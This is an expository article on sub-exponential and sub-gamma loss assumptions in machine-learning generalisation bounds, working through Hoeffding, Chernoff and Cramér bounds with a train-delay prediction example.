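# Sub-exponential loss assumptions in generalisation bounds

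## What does a generalisation bound claim, and why do rare large losses matter?

In machine learning, a generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on a sample of examples. Engineers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numerical weights inside it, until its errors on the sample are small. Its errors on other examples may still be large, because a flexible model can fit chance features of the sample along with the real pattern. The simplest generalisation bounds assume that the error on a single example, called the loss, never exceeds a known limit. Many common error measures have no such limit, so bounds for them need a different assumption. A common one is that the loss is sub-exponential, which means roughly that the probability of a large loss falls at least exponentially fast as the loss grows.

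### Loss, risk and gap

Suppose a network with parameters θ predicts how many minutes late a train will arrive. One data point z consists of the network's inputs (the route, the hour and the weather) and the actual delay. The loss ℓ(θ, z) measures how wrong the prediction is, with zero for a perfect one. Here it is the squared error, so a forecast of 5 minutes for a train that comes 8 minutes late has a loss of 9. If the errors on five journeys are 3, 1, 2, 0 and 4 minutes, the losses are 9, 1, 4, 0 and 16, and their mean is 6.

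That mean is the empirical risk, L̂(θ), the average loss over n sampled points. The population risk, L(θ), is the average loss over the whole distribution from which the journeys come. We can't compute it because we don't know the distribution. The difference L(θ) − L̂(θ) is the generalisation gap. If the true average is 10, the gap is 4, and the network is worse than its score on the five journeys suggests. Since the population risk is the empirical risk plus the gap, a limit on the gap gives a computable limit on the population risk. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) therefore focuses on bounding the gap. It covers only new data from the same distribution as the sample, so its theory doesn't apply to a network trained on Swiss trains and used on Indian ones.

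### What δ refers to

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define a generalisation bound as a statement of this form:

P( L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + ε(n, δ) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is a margin that depends on the sample size, and δ is a small number that the user picks, such as 0.01. The probability P is over the draw of the sample. For a fixed network, L(θ) is an unknown constant, not a random variable.

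If a thousand analysts each drew their own n journeys and reported L̂(θ) + ε with δ = 0.01, we would expect at most about ten of them to report a figure below the true risk. Those analysts could not tell from their own data that their figure was too low. The 99% refers to samples, not individual journeys, so a network that is badly wrong on half of all trains can still have a valid bound at δ = 0.01, though the bound will be large. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives a typical result, a certificate that the risk is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99.

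### Hoeffding's bound

For losses between 0 and 1 the standard margin comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For one fixed θ, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )

where log is the natural logarithm. To use it on the trains, swap the squared error for a cruder loss: 1 if the forecast misses by more than five minutes, 0 otherwise. Suppose the network misses on 8% of 10,000 fresh journeys that played no part in its training. With δ = 0.01 the margin is the square root of 4.605/20,000, or about 0.015, so the true miss rate is at most about 9.5%. Extra confidence is cheap. Cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the margin only to 0.026. Precision is more expensive, and half the margin takes four times as many journeys.

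Hoeffding's bound requires no knowledge of the data distribution, but it does require the loss to have an upper limit. For losses between 0 and C, the margin is C times as large as for losses between 0 and 1. If the loss has no upper limit, the formula gives no bound. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lists the squared, absolute, Huber and cross-entropy losses as standard examples of unbounded losses, and these cover most of what people minimise when they train a network.

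Squared error has a ceiling only if both the predictions and the true values stay within known limits. One can always assume such limits, but loose ones make the bound too large to be useful. If the train company guarantees that no forecast is off by more than a week, C is about 100 million squared minutes. With 10,000 journeys, the bound is still valid, but its margin is about 1.5 million, while the estimated risk is 6.

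Cross-entropy, or log-loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. As Bazinet and colleagues note, it tends to infinity as that probability goes to zero. If a language model gives the correct next word a probability of one in a billion, its loss on that word is about 21. Researchers can cap the loss by keeping every predicted probability above some small constant, as *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) does by mixing in a little of the uniform distribution, but the bound then applies to the altered loss.

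### The event that the sample misses

The lack of an upper limit on the loss matters even if nobody has seen a loss of 100 million, because a sample can look well behaved and still give a badly wrong estimate of the mean.

Go back to squared error, with a sample of n = 1,000 journeys. Suppose that on one journey in 100,000 a landslide closes the line and the forecast is off by 1,000 minutes, for a loss of 1,000,000. All other journeys have an average loss of 6. The landslide has probability 1/(100n), so the chance that a sample contains none is

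(1 − 1/(100n))ⁿ ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99

and this comes out at 99% whatever n is. In those 99% of samples the empirical risk is somewhere around 6. But the landslide adds 1,000,000/100,000 = 10 to the population risk, which is therefore about 16. More than 60% of the risk comes from an event that 99 samples in 100 do not contain.

In the remaining 1% of samples there is almost always a single landslide, which adds 1,000 to the average and raises the empirical risk to about 1,006. The empirical risk is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over all samples, since 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 1,006 is about 16. This is little help to an analyst with only one sample, whose estimate will be either much too low or far too high.

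More data would reveal this kind of landslide, since a million journeys would include about ten of them. But there could be a rarer event with a larger loss and a probability of one in 100 million, and the same arithmetic would then apply to a million journeys.

Estimating the uncertainty from the sample fails too. Analysts usually compute a standard error from the spread of the observed losses and rely on the central limit theorem to justify it. If the sample contains no landslide, the observed spread is small, so the standard error is also small and the analyst is confident in a wrong estimate. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) surveyed software that estimates properties of random systems by simulation. They found that many tools produce intervals that are wrong more often than their stated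 confidence level allows, often because the tools rely on the central limit theorem.

Rare large losses are not a problem when the loss is between 0 and 1, because an event of probability 1/(100n) can add at most 1/(100n) to the risk. For n = 10,000 that is one millionth, while Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.01 is about 0.015, or roughly 15,000 times as large.

How often real systems incur rare large losses is an empirical question, but wide use makes such losses more likely to occur. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people use these models so heavily that behaviour which never occurred during development is likely to become prominent in deployment.

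Could a cleverer formula than the sample mean get round the problem? In 1956 the statisticians R. R. Bahadur and L. J. Savage proved that it could not. If the data can take arbitrarily large positive and negative values, any confidence interval for the mean that is valid for every distribution with a finite mean has infinite expected length. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a short proof, which is the landslide in general form:

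1. Start from any distribution and pick any number y above its mean.
2. Mix in a tiny probability η of one enormous value, just large enough to pull the mean up to y.
3. A sample of n points from the new distribution includes the enormous value with probability at most nη. Otherwise it looks exactly like a sample from the old one.
4. A valid interval must contain y with probability at least 1 − δ under the new distribution, so it must contain y with probability at least 1 − δ − nη under the old one.
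5. There is no limit on the enormous value, so η can be as small as one likes, and the term nη drops out.

Since y was arbitrary, the interval must cover every possible value of y. Losses cannot be negative, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but these steps use only large positive values. Therefore, for an unbounded non-negative loss, any upper bound on the risk that is valid for every distribution with a finite mean must be infinite on at least a fraction 1 − δ of samples.

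A finite bound requires an assumption about the distribution, and we cannot fully check that assumption from the sample. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists what existing procedures assume: a known range, a known variance proxy (a constant that stands in for the variance), or a condition on moments or tails strong enough to control large values.

### Moment-generating functions

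Stating a tail condition requires a quantity that is sensitive to rare large values. The moment-generating function (MGF) of a random variable X is the mean of exp(λX) as a function of the number λ. When λ is positive, the exponential gives large values of X much more weight, so even very rare ones noticeably affect the mean.

A loss X that equals 10 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise has a small mean (0.01) and a small variance (about 0.1). At λ = 1, however, exp(λX) is about 22,026 when X = 10. The MGF is therefore about 23, and the rare large loss contributes about 22 of that.

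The cumulant-generating function (CGF) is the logarithm of the MGF. The logarithm is useful because the CGFs of independent variables add, so the CGF of a sum over n independent data points is the sum of n CGFs. The mean is usually subtracted from X first, which gives the centred CGF. Near λ = 0, the centred CGF is approximately λ²/2 times the variance. For the loss just described, this approximation gives 0.05 at λ = 1, but the true value is about 3.1, more than sixty times as large.

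Hoeffding's bound follows from this. Any variable confined to an interval of length 1 has a centred CGF of at most λ²/8, for every λ and whatever its distribution. (The variance of such a variable is at most 1/4, and the approximation gives λ²/8 when the variance is exactly 1/4.) Alquier derives the bound by summing the n differences L(θ) − ℓ(θ, zᵢ), one for each data point. The sum has a CGF of at most nλ²/8. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative variable exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k, so the gap exceeds s with probability at most exp(nλ²/8 − nλs). This is smallest at λ = 4s, where it equals exp(−2ns²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for s gives the margin √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

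The derivation uses the ceiling on the loss only to obtain the λ²/8 term. With a different limit on the CGF, the remaining steps still work but the numbers change. The sub-exponential condition is such a limit, but it applies only to λ close to zero. Some variables do not satisfy even this condition. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give the example of the lognormal distribution (the exponential of a normal variable), whose mean, variance and all higher moments are finite. It has no MGF because the mean of exp(λX) is infinite for every positive λ.

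### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

Hoeffding's bound also requires θ to be fixed before the sample arrives. Training violates this because it picks θ for its low loss on the sample, and the lowest loss among many candidates is partly due to luck. Alquier states that the bound cannot apply to a θ that minimises the empirical risk. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") address this by using probability distributions over parameters instead of a single θ.

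The prior π is a distribution over parameter settings, chosen by the analyst before seeing the data. The posterior ρ is another such distribution, chosen afterwards, and it typically puts most of its weight on settings with low loss on the sample. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but ρ need not be computed from π by Bayes' rule.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(ρ, π), measures how far the posterior ρ has moved from the prior π. It is the mean of log(ρ(θ)/π(θ)) when θ is drawn from ρ, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues illustrate it with dice. Let π be a fair die and ρ a loaded one that shows only even numbers, each equally often. Every even number is twice as likely under ρ as under π, so KL(ρ, π) = log 2, about 0.69. If π is instead the loaded die and ρ the fair one, the divergence is infinite, because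 the fair die can show odd numbers and the loaded one cannot. Likewise, KL(ρ, π) is infinite if the posterior gives positive probability to a region of parameters that has zero probability under the prior.

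## What does it mean for a loss to be sub-exponential?

Fix one parameter setting θ and draw a random data point z. Let X = ℓ(θ, z) − L(θ) be the difference between the loss on that point and its mean. The loss of θ is sub-exponential with variance proxy ν² and scale parameter b if

log E[exp(λX)] ≤ λ²ν²/2 for every λ with |λ| ≤ 1/b

where E is the mean over the data distribution. Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds*, state the condition in this form. The right-hand side is the centred CGF of a normal variable with variance ν². For λ between −1/b and 1/b, then, the loss must have a CGF no larger than that of a normal variable. Outside that range there is no requirement at all, and the CGF may be infinite.

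If the inequality holds for every λ, the loss is sub-Gaussian. The simplest example is a loss bounded between 0 and C. Hoeffding's lemma bounds its centred CGF by λ²C²/8, so it is sub-Gaussian with ν² = C²/4. Every sub-Gaussian loss is also sub-exponential, with the same ν² and any b.

The constants depend on the units of the loss. If the train company measures delays in seconds instead of minutes, every squared error and b grow by a factor of 3,600, and ν² grows by a factor of 3,600². The constants also depend on θ, because the network makes different errors with different parameters.

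### Squared Gaussian error

Suppose the errors of the train network are normal with mean zero and variance s². The loss is the squared error, so its mean is s². Its MGF is

E[exp(λℓ)] = ∫ exp(λr²) · exp(−r²/(2s²)) / √(2πs²) dr = 1/√(1 − 2s²λ)

because the two exponentials combine into another normal curve, with variance s²/(1 − 2s²λ). This works only while 2s²λ is below 1. From λ = 1/(2s²) onwards the integrand no longer shrinks as r grows, and the integral is infinite. The loss is therefore not sub-Gaussian for any ν².

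Taking the logarithm and subtracting λs² gives the centred CGF:

K(λ) = −½ log(1 − 2s²λ) − s²λ

To find ν² and b, write u = 2s²λ and expand the logarithm:

K = ½(u²/2 + u³/3 + u⁴/4 + …)

1. The first term is u²/4 = λ²s⁴. Near zero the centred CGF is λ²/2 times the variance, so the variance of the loss is 2s⁴.
2. For u between 0 and ½, replace every denominator by 2. This can only increase the sum, which becomes a geometric series, so K ≤ u²/(4(1 − u)).
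3. Since 1 − u is at least ½, it follows that K ≤ u²/2 = 2s⁴λ².
4. For u between −½ and 0 the terms alternate in sign and K is at most u²/4, so the same limit holds.

The condition |u| ≤ ½ means |λ| ≤ 1/(4s²), which gives b = 4s². Setting 2s⁴λ² equal to λ²ν²/2 gives ν² = 4s⁴. Squared Gaussian error is therefore sub-exponential with these parameters. If s² = 6, which matches the average loss on the five journeys, then ν² = 144 and b = 24, while the variance of the squared error is 72.

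These constants are convenient but not the best possible. Evaluating K at the end of the range shows that ν² = 3.09s⁴ is enough for b = 4s², and that ν² = 4s⁴ still works with b = 3s². The smallest valid ν² goes to infinity as b falls towards 2s², and decreases towards the variance, 2s⁴, as b grows. A loss therefore has many valid pairs of variance proxy and scale parameter, and an author picks one.

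Step 2 also gives a bound that follows the CGF more closely. Written in terms of λ, it is

K(λ) ≤ λ²(2s⁴) / (2(1 − 2s²λ)) for λ between 0 and 1/(2s²)

A loss is sub-gamma if its centred cumulant generating function (CGF) is at most λ²ν²/(2(1 − bλ)) for λ between 0 and 1/b. This bound goes to infinity as λ approaches 1/b. The squared error of a zero-mean Gaussian with standard deviation s meets the condition with ν² = 2s⁴ and b = 2s². Its variance proxy ν² therefore equals the variance of the loss, and its true CGF also goes to infinity as λ approaches 1/b.

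Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif use a two-sided version, with |λ| in the denominator, and show how to convert between the conditions. A sub-exponential variable with constants (ν², b) is sub-gamma with the same constants. A sub-gamma variable with constants (ν², b) is sub-exponential with (2ν², 2b), because 1 − b|λ| is at least ½ when |λ| ≤ 1/(2b). The second rule converts (2s⁴, 2s²) to (4s⁴, 4s²) again.

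Sub-gamma pairs aren't unique either, but a larger proxy does not always allow a smaller scale. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Feasible Frontiers for Sub-Gamma Envelopes*, worked out the smallest scale for each proxy for a broad family of distributions. They found that for gamma distributions, which include squared Gaussian error, the smallest scale does not depend on the proxy. For squared Gaussian error it is 2s², because the MGF is infinite for λ ≥ 1/(2s²), whatever the choice of ν².

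### Why the proxy exceeds the variance

Call the variance of the loss V. For small λ, the centred CGF is

λ²V/2 + λ³E[X³]/6 + smaller terms

Dividing by λ²/2 and letting λ go to zero shows that ν² must be at least V. Equality requires E[X³] = 0, because otherwise the cubic term would be positive for small λ of one sign and violate the bound. Most losses have many small values and a few large ones, which makes E[X³] positive. (For squared Gaussian error it is 8s⁶.) For such a loss the sub-exponential proxy is strictly larger than the variance, whatever b is. The sub-gamma proxy can equal the variance even when the loss is skewed, because the sub-gamma bound includes a cubic term. Every centred variable with a finite MGF near zero is sub-gamma with some b and a proxy equal to its variance.

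The variance depends only on the CGF's curvature at λ = 0, while the proxy has to bound the CGF for λ up to 1/b, where rare large losses have more influence. This makes the proxy much harder to estimate from data. Liu, Xu and Xing (2026), in *Estimation of the sub-Gaussian parameter*, define the best sub-Gaussian proxy as the largest value of (2/λ²) log E[exp(λX)] over all λ, and remark that its estimation is not yet well understood.

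The gap can be large even for a loss that takes only two values. Take the 0–1 loss of a classifier with error rate p. Its variance is p(1 − p), and its best sub-Gaussian proxy is

ν² = (1 − 2p) / (2 log((1 − p)/p))

At p = 0.01 the variance is 0.0099 and the proxy is 0.98/(2 × 4.595), or about 0.107. That is less than half of Hoeffding's 0.25, which holds for every error rate, but almost eleven times the variance. *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019) shows that the proxy equals the variance only at p = ½.

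Kearns and Saul (1998) gave the formula in *Large Deviation Methods for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, where they used it to bound probabilities in networks of binary variables. They looked for the λ that maximises the ratio of the CGF to λ², and found that the ratio's derivative vanishes at λ = 2 log((1 − p)/p). They only sketched the proof that this point is the maximum. Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass*, tried and failed to complete that proof, so they proved the inequality differently. For every p some λ gives equality, so no smaller proxy works for all λ.

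For p = 0.01 the critical λ is about 9.19, where exp(λ) is 99², or 9,801, so each error counts 9,801 times as much in the MGF as a correct answer. Errors are 1% of cases but make up 99% of the MGF. The sub-Gaussian proxy is large because its bound has to hold even at this λ.

### How b keeps the proxy near the variance

The sub-exponential condition can leave that value of λ out. With b = 1, only λ between −1 and 1 matter, and there the CGF is still close to its quadratic approximation. Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif derive the smallest possible proxy for each b. If 1/b is at least the critical λ, it is Kearns and Saul's value. Otherwise it is 2b²K(1/b), where K is the centred CGF of the 0–1 loss:

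K(λ) = log(1 − p + p·exp(λ)) − pλ

At p = 0.01 this gives:

| b | Range of λ | Smallest ν² | ν² divided by the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | up to 10 | 0.107 | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | up to 2 | 0.0210 | 2.1 |
| 1 | up to 1 | 0.0141 | 1.42 |
| 2 | up to 0.5 | 0.0117 | 1.18 |
| 10 | up to 0.1 | 0.0102 | 1.03 |

The formula relies on the ratio of the CGF to λ² increasing until the critical λ and decreasing after it. Berend and Kontorovich left this step as an open problem, and E. Schlemm proved it in 2016.

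Any loss between 0 and C is sub-exponential with b = C and ν² equal to 1.5 times its variance. To see this, note that a variable with mean zero, variance V and absolute value at most C is sub-gamma with proxy V and scale C/3. Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif also show that a sub-gamma variable with proxy V and scale c is sub-exponential with proxy V·b/(b − c) for any b above c. Setting c = C/3 and b = C gives a proxy of 1.5V. For the classifier with a 1% error rate, this is 0.0149, close to the best possible 0.0141 and far below Hoeffding's 0.25.

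The same recipe applies to the one-in-100,000 landslide. If no journey has a larger loss, C is 1,000,000. The landslide alone adds about 10 million to the variance, so ν² is at least 15 million and b is 1 million. The loss is still sub-exponential, but its constants are enormous compared with the average loss of 6 on ordinary journeys. We therefore learn little from knowing that a loss is sub-exponential unless we also know ν² and b.

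### Equivalent conditions

Many papers define sub-exponential variables without mentioning a variance proxy. For a variable X with mean zero, each of these conditions holds for some finite constant exactly when the definition above holds for some ν² and b:

- **Exponential tail.** P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−t/K) for every t ≥ 0.
- **Moment growth.** E[|X|ᵐ] ≤ 2·m!·Kᵐ for every whole number m ≥ 1. Roughly, the m-th root of the m-th moment grows no faster than m.
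- **Finite MGF near zero.** E[exp(λX)] is finite for every λ in some interval around zero.
- **Finite ψ₁ norm.** This norm, which *On the Concentration of the Minimizers of Empirical Risks* (2023) uses as its definition, is the smallest K for which E[exp(|X|/K)] ≤ 2.

One can prove the equivalence by going round in a circle, starting from a ψ₁ norm of K:

1. By Markov's inequality, exp(|X|/K) exceeds exp(t/K) with probability at most 2exp(−t/K). This is the exponential tail.
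2. The m-th moment is the integral of m·tᵐ⁻¹·P(|X| ≥ t) over t. Inserting the exponential tail gives 2·m!·Kᵐ.
3. Expand exp(λX) as a power series and take the mean. The linear term vanishes because X has mean zero, and the factorials cancel, so the MGF is at most 1 + 2(λ²K² + |λ|³K³ + …). For |λ| ≤ 1/(2K) the sum in brackets is at most 2λ²K², so the MGF is at most 1 + 4λ²K², which is below exp(4λ²K²). This is the sub-exponential condition with ν² = 8K² and b = 2K.
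4. The sub-exponential condition makes the MGF finite at λ = 1/b and at λ = −1/b, so E[exp(|X|/b)] is finite, and at most 2exp(ν²/(2b²)). Replacing b by a larger number brings this mean down to 2. By Jensen's inequality, b + ν²/(2b log 2) is large enough, so the ψ₁ norm is finite.

The last step requires only that the MGF be finite on both sides of zero, so the third condition is also equivalent to the others. For a non-negative loss, the MGF is always finite at negative λ, because exp(λℓ) is at most 1. Such a loss is therefore sub-exponential if and only if E[exp(λℓ)] is finite for at least one positive λ.

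These conditions agree up to constants, which can be large. Converting a ψ₁ norm of K through each condition in turn and back again gives an upper limit of about 4.9K for the same norm. For the classifier with a 1% error rate, the ψ₁ norm of the centred loss is about 0.217. Step 3 turns this into ν² ≈ 0.38, which is worse than Hoeffding's 0.25 and about 38 times the variance. Precision is lost because a single number has to describe both the typical spread and the size of rare losses.

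A sharper proof can reduce the constant factors lost in converting between definitions, but not remove them. In the sub-Gaussian case the corresponding norm is ψ₂, the smallest K for which E[exp(X²/K²)] ≤ 2. *Sharp constants relating the sub-Gaussian norm and the sub-Gaussian parameter* (2026) shows that the smallest valid variance proxy lies between 0.375 and 0.693 times the squared norm. A normal variable attains the lower value and a fair coin with values +1 and −1 attains the upper one, so the norm alone determines the proxy only to within a factor of about 1.85.

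### One θ or an average over many

Some PAC-Bayes papers put a similar condition on an average over parameters. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) calls a loss sub-gamma if the inequality holds for an MGF averaged over both the data and a prior π. It also reverses the sign, using the risk minus the loss, and considers only positive λ.

Linear regression shows how much this matters. Suppose the inputs x are normal with variance σₓ² in each coordinate, the label is w*·x plus normal noise of variance σ², and a model with weights w predicts w·x. For a fixed w the error is normal with variance

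s² = σₓ²‖w − w*‖² + σ²

so the squared error is sub-exponential with ν² = 4s⁴ and b = 4s². Each w satisfies the condition, but s² grows without limit as w moves away from w*, so no single pair of constants covers every w.

The two-sided condition fails when the MGF is averaged over a normal prior on w, even though the loss is sub-exponential for every individual w. For any positive λ, the prior gives some probability to weights with s² above 1/(2λ), where the MGF of the loss is infinite, so the average is infinite too. With the sign reversed, the average is finite for small λ, and Germain and colleagues obtain finite constants for this example. Their variance factor increases with the number of inputs, whereas the constants for a fixed w depend on that number only through s².

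### Clashes in terminology and constants

In the literature on heavy tails, "subexponential" has almost the opposite meaning. It describes distributions whose tails shrink more slowly than any exponential, so that a very large sum of independent draws is almost always due to one huge draw. The lognormal distribution, which has no MGF, is subexponential in that sense but not in the sense used here. No distribution belongs to both classes. A footnote in *Sub-Poisson distributions* (2025) calls the light-tailed meaning sub-exponential "tail mass" and the heavy-tailed meaning sub-exponential "tail decay". Authors use both spellings, with and without the hyphen, for either meaning.

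Even for light tails, *Sub-Gaussian and subexponential fluctuation-response inequalities* (2020) notes that there is no consensus on the definition. The differences are mostly factors of two or three, which matter as soon as someone puts numbers into a bound:

- Berend and Kontorovich write the limit on the MGF as exp(Ct²), where t plays the role of λ. Their C is half of ν², so for an error rate of 1% it is 0.053 and not 0.107.
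- Some definitions restrict λ to |λ| ≤ 1/(2b) instead of |λ| ≤ 1/b. The constants for squared Gaussian error are then ν² = 4s⁴ and b = 2s², although nothing about the loss has changed.
- Chen and Wang point to an earlier paper on beta distributions whose scale parameter is three times theirs, because its tail bound divides the parameter by three.

The variance offers a partial check on a formula copied from elsewhere. In any of these conventions, the coefficient of λ² in the upper bound on the centred CGF must be at least half the variance. For squared Gaussian error, half the variance is s⁴, so a smaller coefficient means the formula is missing a factor.

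## How does the condition bound the error of one fixed model, and which tail does it need?

If the parameter setting θ is fixed before the sample is drawn, the n losses are independent draws from one distribution. When that distribution is sub-exponential with constants ν² and b, the standard way to limit the gap L(θ) − L̂(θ) is the Chernoff bound, which generalises the argument behind Hoeffding's bound. With a sub-exponential loss, however, the Chernoff bound's free parameter λ can't go above 1/b.

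### The Chernoff bound

For λ > 0, let J(λ) be the logarithm of E[exp(λ(L(θ) − ℓ(θ, z)))]. This is the centred CGF of the loss, evaluated at −λ.

1. The gap times n is the sum of the n differences L(θ) − ℓ(θ, zᵢ). The gap is at least t exactly when exp(λ × sum) is at least exp(λnt).
2. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a gap of t or more is at most the mean of exp(λ × sum), divided by exp(λnt).
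3. The points are independent, so that mean is the product of n equal means, each of them exp(J(λ)). Therefore

P( L(θ) − L̂(θ) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−n(λt − J(λ)))

4. This is true for every λ > 0, so take the λ that makes λt − J(λ) largest. The best λ depends on t and on the distribution but not on the sample, so choosing it costs nothing.

Squaring the gap in step 1, instead of exponentiating it, leads to Chebyshev's inequality. *Basic Probability Inequalities for Sums of Independent Random Variables* gives both this inequality and the Chernoff bound. Chebyshev's inequality requires only a finite variance V, and it bounds the probability of a deviation of t or more by V/(nt²). If a network's errors are normal with mean zero and variance s² = 1, its squared-error loss has mean 1 and variance 2. With n = 100, Chebyshev's margin is 1.41 at δ = 0.01 and 141 at δ = 10⁻⁶, because the margin grows with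 1/√δ. The Chernoff margin depends on δ only through log(1/δ).

### Two regimes

The sub-exponential condition says that J(λ) ≤ λ²ν²/2 for λ up to 1/b. Step 4 then means maximising λt − λ²ν²/2 over that range. Rinaldo and Zhu (2015), in *Lecture 4*, a set of notes for a statistics course, split the problem into two cases. Without the ceiling, the best choice is λ = t/ν². If t is at most ν²/b, this λ is within the range, and the exponent is t²/(2ν²). If t is larger, the expression is still rising when λ reaches 1/b, so λ = 1/b is the best available choice. The exponent is then t/b − ν²/(2b²), which is at least t/(2b) because ν²/b is less than t. So

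P( L(θ) − L̂(θ) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−nt²/(2ν²)) for t up to ν²/b, and ≤ exp(−nt/(2b)) beyond

The condition treats positive and negative λ alike, so the same limits apply to L̂(θ) − L(θ).

In the first regime the average loss has a tail like that of a normal variable with variance ν²/n. In the second regime the tail is only exponential, and its rate of decay depends on b but not on the variance proxy.

To get a margin for a given δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

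L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + max{ √(2ν² log(1/δ)/n), 2b log(1/δ)/n }

The square root is the larger term once n is at least 2b² log(1/δ)/ν². For the squared error with s = 1, the earlier constants are ν² = 4 and b = 4, so with δ = 0.01 the switch comes at n = 37. At n = 100 the margin is √(8 × 4.605/100), or about 0.61. At n = 10 the other term is larger and the margin is 8 × 4.605/10, or about 3.7. Raising the confidence widens the margin faster there, because the margin is proportional to log(1/δ) rather than its square root. With δ at one in a million, the square root is no longer the larger term at n = 100, and the margin is 1.1, compared with 141 from Chebyshev's inequality.

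Part of the 3.7 comes from rounding t/b − ν²/(2b²) down to t/(2b). Without that rounding, the margin at n = 10 is b log(1/δ)/n + ν²/(2b), or 2.3. The sub-gamma condition avoids the two cases. For a loss that satisfies it with constants ν² and b, *Basic Probability Inequalities* shows that L̂(θ) exceeds L(θ) by at most √(2ν² log(1/δ)/n) + b log(1/δ)/n. Squared Gaussian error is sub-gamma with ν² = 2 and b = 2, so the margin is 0.52 at n = 100 and 2.3 at n = 10.

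An analyst can pick a different sub-exponential pair for each sample size. The pair (4, 4) gives a looser bound than necessary when n is large, because only small values of λ matter there and ν² could be closer to the variance. With b = 40, the smallest valid ν² is 2.07. At n = 10,000, the pair (2.07, 40) gives a margin of 0.044, compared with 0.061 for (4, 4). The constants describe the distribution, not the sample, so this choice is valid as long as the analyst makes it without looking at the data.

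If the points are independent but come from different distributions, say half the journeys from a mountain line and half from a flat one, the bound still holds with small changes. Duchi, in *Concentration inequalities and tail bounds*, replaces ν² with the average of the variance proxies and b with the largest scale parameter. So a single point with a very large b puts the whole sample in the second regime.

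### The Cramér transform

The sub-exponential condition replaces J by a parabola, which loses something. Using J itself gives the best exponent that the Chernoff method can produce:

I(t) = the largest value of λt − J(λ) over λ > 0

This function of t, written I(t), is called the Cramér transform or rate function, and the Chernoff bound becomes exp(−n·I(t)). *PAC-Chernoff Bounds* (Masegosa and Ortega, 2025) defines it this way for the generalisation gap and also gives its inverse, which converts a confidence level into a margin. That margin is the smallest value of (J(λ) + log(1/δ)/n)/λ over λ > 0.

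For squared Gaussian error with s = 1, J(λ) = λ − ½ log(1 + 2λ). Setting the derivative of λt − J(λ) to zero gives λ = t/(2(1 − t)), and so

I(t) = ½(−log(1 − t) − t) for a gap L(θ) − L̂(θ) of t

The same calculation with the sign reversed gives the exponent ½(t − log(1 + t)) for the excess L̂(θ) − L(θ). For small t, both exponents are close to t²/4. The sub-exponential exponent with ν² = 4 is t²/8, so using the pair (4, 4) requires twice as many samples even for small deviations.

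The exact answer is known in this example, because n times the empirical risk has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. With δ = 0.01 the margins are:

| | L − L̂, n = 100 | L − L̂, n = 10 | L̂ − L, n = 100 | L̂ − L, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-exponential (4, 4) | 0.61 | 3.7 | 0.61 | 3.7 |
| Cramér transform | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Exact | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 1.3 |

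The Cramér transform still does not give the exact probability at these sample sizes. At n = 100, an excess of 0.36 has probability 0.01, but the Chernoff bound on that probability is about 0.07. The exponent does become exact as n grows. For a fixed t, the true probability p satisfies −log(p)/n → I(t), so no other method can give a better exponential rate. Cramér proved the first theorem of this kind in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938, English translation 2018), and mathematicians regard it as the start of large-deviation theory.

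The proof works by changing the distribution so that the rare event becomes typical. For an excess of t, it goes like this:

1. Reweight the distribution of the loss by exp(λℓ), divided by its mean, and pick λ so that the mean loss is now L + t.
2. By the law of large numbers, almost every large sample from the new distribution has an average loss close to L + t.
3. Convert back. A typical sample of this kind is less likely under the original distribution by a factor of about exp(−n·I(t)). These samples alone therefore give the event a probability of roughly that size, and the Chernoff bound shows that it can't be much more.

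For squared Gaussian error, the reweighted errors are still normal, with variance 1 + t. The most likely way to get an average loss of 1.5 is for all the errors to look like draws from a normal distribution with variance 1.5. The rate I(t) is the KL divergence between the reweighted distribution and the original one.

*Basic Probability Inequalities* estimates how loose the Chernoff bound is at finite n. Measured as a margin, the gap is generally at most of order √(V/n). In the example with n = 100, √(V/n) is 0.14 and the actual gap is 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13.

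Masegosa and Ortega point out that the Chernoff bound is loose for small gaps and tight for the largest possible ones. Under the 0–1 loss, for example, the gap for a network with miss rate p reaches its maximum, p, when the sample contains no misses. This happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is exactly what the bound gives. So if a network makes no misses on 459 fresh journeys, its miss rate is below 1% with 99% confidence. Hoeffding's margin for the same sample is 7%.

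### Bounding the risk from above

In the first row of the table, where n = 10, the sub-exponential bound limits the gap to 3.7, but the gap can never exceed 1 because L(θ) is 1 and L̂(θ) can't be negative. For the pair (4, 4), the second regime begins at t = ν²/b = 1, so it doesn't limit how far the sample can understate the risk and matters only when the sample overstates it.

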